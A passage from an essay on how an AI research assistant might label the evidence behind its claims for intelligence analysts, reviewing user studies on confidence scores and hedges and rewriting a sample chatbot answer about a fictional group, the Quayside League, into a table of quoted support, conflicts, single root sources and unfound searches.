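| Half the answers hedged impersonally | 78% | 68% |
| Half the answers hedged in the first person | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | – | 74% |

The first-person hedges clearly helped, while the effect of the impersonal ones could have been due to chance. But the people who did best had no AI answers, and nearly all of them searched the web. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges seem to have made people warier in general, which helps when half the answers are false. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same wariness might lead people to reject more true answers than false ones.

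Confidence labels had less effect in a much larger experiment. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a drug. Most of the screenshots indicated high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made an equally small difference. Participants saw only one answer each and had no reason to act on it, which may have made the labels seem unimportant.

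Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight young people suggest another reason. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already done the checking: "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

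Detailed uncertainty scores can lead people to check a model's answers less. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and showed the model's uncertainty in one of three ways or not at all. When each step of the reasoning had its own score, people clicked a link on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores. Their web searches fell from 34% to 25%, and they were no more accurate (65% and 66%). The researchers think people used the step-by-step scores to judge the answer instead of leaving the page to check it. Colouring individual words by the model's uncertainty made people agree with the model more often. The participants were not medical professionals, and analysts may behave differently, but a format that labels each claim could also discourage checking.

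### A label for each claim

These experiments suggest that an assistant should describe the evidence for a claim instead of scoring its own confidence. A percentage leaves readers unsure what it measures and may discourage them from looking further. If the assistant quotes its source, they can compare the quotation with the claim. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed liked excerpts because they showed "exactly which part was taken from the source".

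Intelligence standards already separate the kinds of evidence that such labels should distinguish. ODNI tells analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and state gaps in their knowledge. Under the standards of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), analysts should include contradictory information wherever it significantly affects a judgement. Adding circular reporting gives five labels.

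| Label | When to use it | What the assistant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted support | A page contains the claim | The exact words, with the page and its date |
| Inference | No page contains the claim, but others point to it | The claims it rests on and any assumption that connects them |
| Conflict | Pages disagree | A quotation from each, and how each source would know |
| Single root source | Several pages repeat one origin | The origin, and which pages repeat it |
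| Searched and not found | No page settles the question | The searches, the sites they covered and the dates |

Quoted support is the easiest label to check. A simple program can compare the quotation with the page, character by character, and reject it if the words are not there. The program can't detect whether the next sentence retracts the claim, so the analyst should still open the page for anything serious. A single root source is much harder to detect, since two newspapers may have rewritten the same press release without mentioning it. The analyst should not assume that sources are independent just because the "single root source" label is absent.

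The analyst still has to grade the source, because none of the labels means that a claim is true. The assistant should leave words like "likely" out of its labels, because such words belong in the judgement the analyst draws from all the claims together.

This combination of labels is untested. Readers might click fewer links when they see quotations, as they did when they saw Villavicencio and colleagues' scores. The harm would depend on whether the quotation settled the question or left out the sentence that mattered.

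### "Not found" and "did not happen"

The last label is the one that analysts are most likely to misread. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that League members fought at a rally in another town last year. The local press covers such things closely, so a search would have a 90% chance of finding a real fight. If the search finds nothing, and would never report a fight that didn't happen, the probability falls to

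(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4%

Now suppose the town has no newspaper, and the search would find a real fight only 20% of the time. The same empty result then lowers the probability only slightly, to 26%.

A search can miss an event because nobody wrote about it, or because the only report is in another language, behind a paywall or on a site that blocks chatbots. The report may also spell the group's name differently or rank just below the passages that the model receives. Readers can't see these possibilities in the sentence "there is no record of violence", which reads like a finding about the League but only describes the result of the search.

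To say that something did not happen, the assistant needs either evidence that rules it out or a record that would have included it. UEFA lists every match in its competitions, so if West Ham against Maccabi Tel Aviv isn't listed, that is strong evidence that there was no such match. Nobody keeps a complete list of knives at rallies, so finding no report of a knife is weaker evidence that there wasn't one.

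### One answer rewritten

Imagine that the analyst asks about the League and receives this paragraph, with four links at the end:

> The Quayside League has a record of violence. At its May rally in Port Ansel, members attacked bystanders and a man carried a knife. Several sites reported a stabbing, and police made twelve arrests. The League is likely to cause disorder on Saturday.

In the proposed format, the same material looks very different.

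| Claim | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fight took place near the rally | Quoted support | Local newspaper, May: "A fight broke out two streets away" |
| League members took part in it | Conflict | Court ruling: "no member of the League took part". A rival group's blog says that members attacked people, but names no witness. |
| Somebody carried a knife | Quoted support for a weaker claim | Police statement, May: "A member of the public has reported a knife. We have not confirmed this." |
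| Somebody was stabbed | Single root source | The rival group's blog; two other sites copy its account |
| Police made twelve arrests | Searched and not found | Searches for arrests on the police site and in two local newspapers, from May to today, gave no figure. The linked police notice is about road closures. |
| The League has a record of violence | Inference, not supported | It depends on the disputed attack and the stabbing |

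The second row gives the ruling first and then the problem with the blog, because writing only "sources disagree" would make the two sources look equally reliable. The table has no row for Saturday because the assistant has found nothing about the League's plans, and forecasting is the analyst's job.

If he began with a probability of 20%, he has little reason here to raise it. Using the British scale, he could write: "It is highly unlikely that the League will start a fight on Saturday. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we have examined only one of its rallies." This gives the commander a likelihood, a separate statement of confidence and a clear idea of what to ask for next.

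### Warnings, fatigue and copying

An assistant should give specific warnings about doubtful claims instead of a general notice that it can make mistakes. The major chatbots already show such a notice, and Villavicencio and colleagues observe that people often accept wrong answers anyway. The notice appears under true and false answers alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it cannot help anyone choose which claim to check. It may still do some good, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Metzger and colleagues, who found that disclaimers about a model's limitations can reduce excessive trust. People's tendency to ignore warnings is therefore a weak reason to stop expressing doubt.

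Too many specific flags could tire readers just as badly. In a report with 60 claims, 6 of them false, a cautious assistant might flag 30 claims, including 5 of the false ones, while a more selective assistant might flag 10, including 4. The cautious assistant flags one more error, but an analyst with time to check only ten flagged claims would find, on average, fewer than two errors with it and all four with the selective one. Flags can also lead readers to reject true information. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

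Some hedges are useless even when there are few of them. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", where "I don't know" would be enough. An assistant can save its readers effort by leaving out claims that nobody needs, showing plain quotations without a warning, and putting first any doubtful claims that would change a decision.

Copying is the most serious problem because a caveat can help the analyst but never reach the commander. In an experiment described in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a model's answers and recorded what 77 participants did with them during tasks such as summarising an article and planning a trip. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews the experiment and reports that participants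 who relied too much on the model often pasted whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task first.

The experiment did not track caveats, but it suggests putting them in the sentence itself. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph will keep any doubt expressed in the text but lose a coloured highlight, a pop-up or a notice at the foot of the screen. Deleting one word from "A man carried a knife (unconfirmed)" leaves an unqualified claim. "A caller told police that a man had a knife" is harder to distort, because removing the caller requires rewriting the sentence.

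Even then, a determined or hurried editor may remove the label. The doubts about Iraq's mobile plants disappeared between one assessment and the next, and no software was involved. Forces that keep incident records in a database could give the label its own compulsory field, so that "single root source" stays attached to the stabbing when somebody shortens the text.
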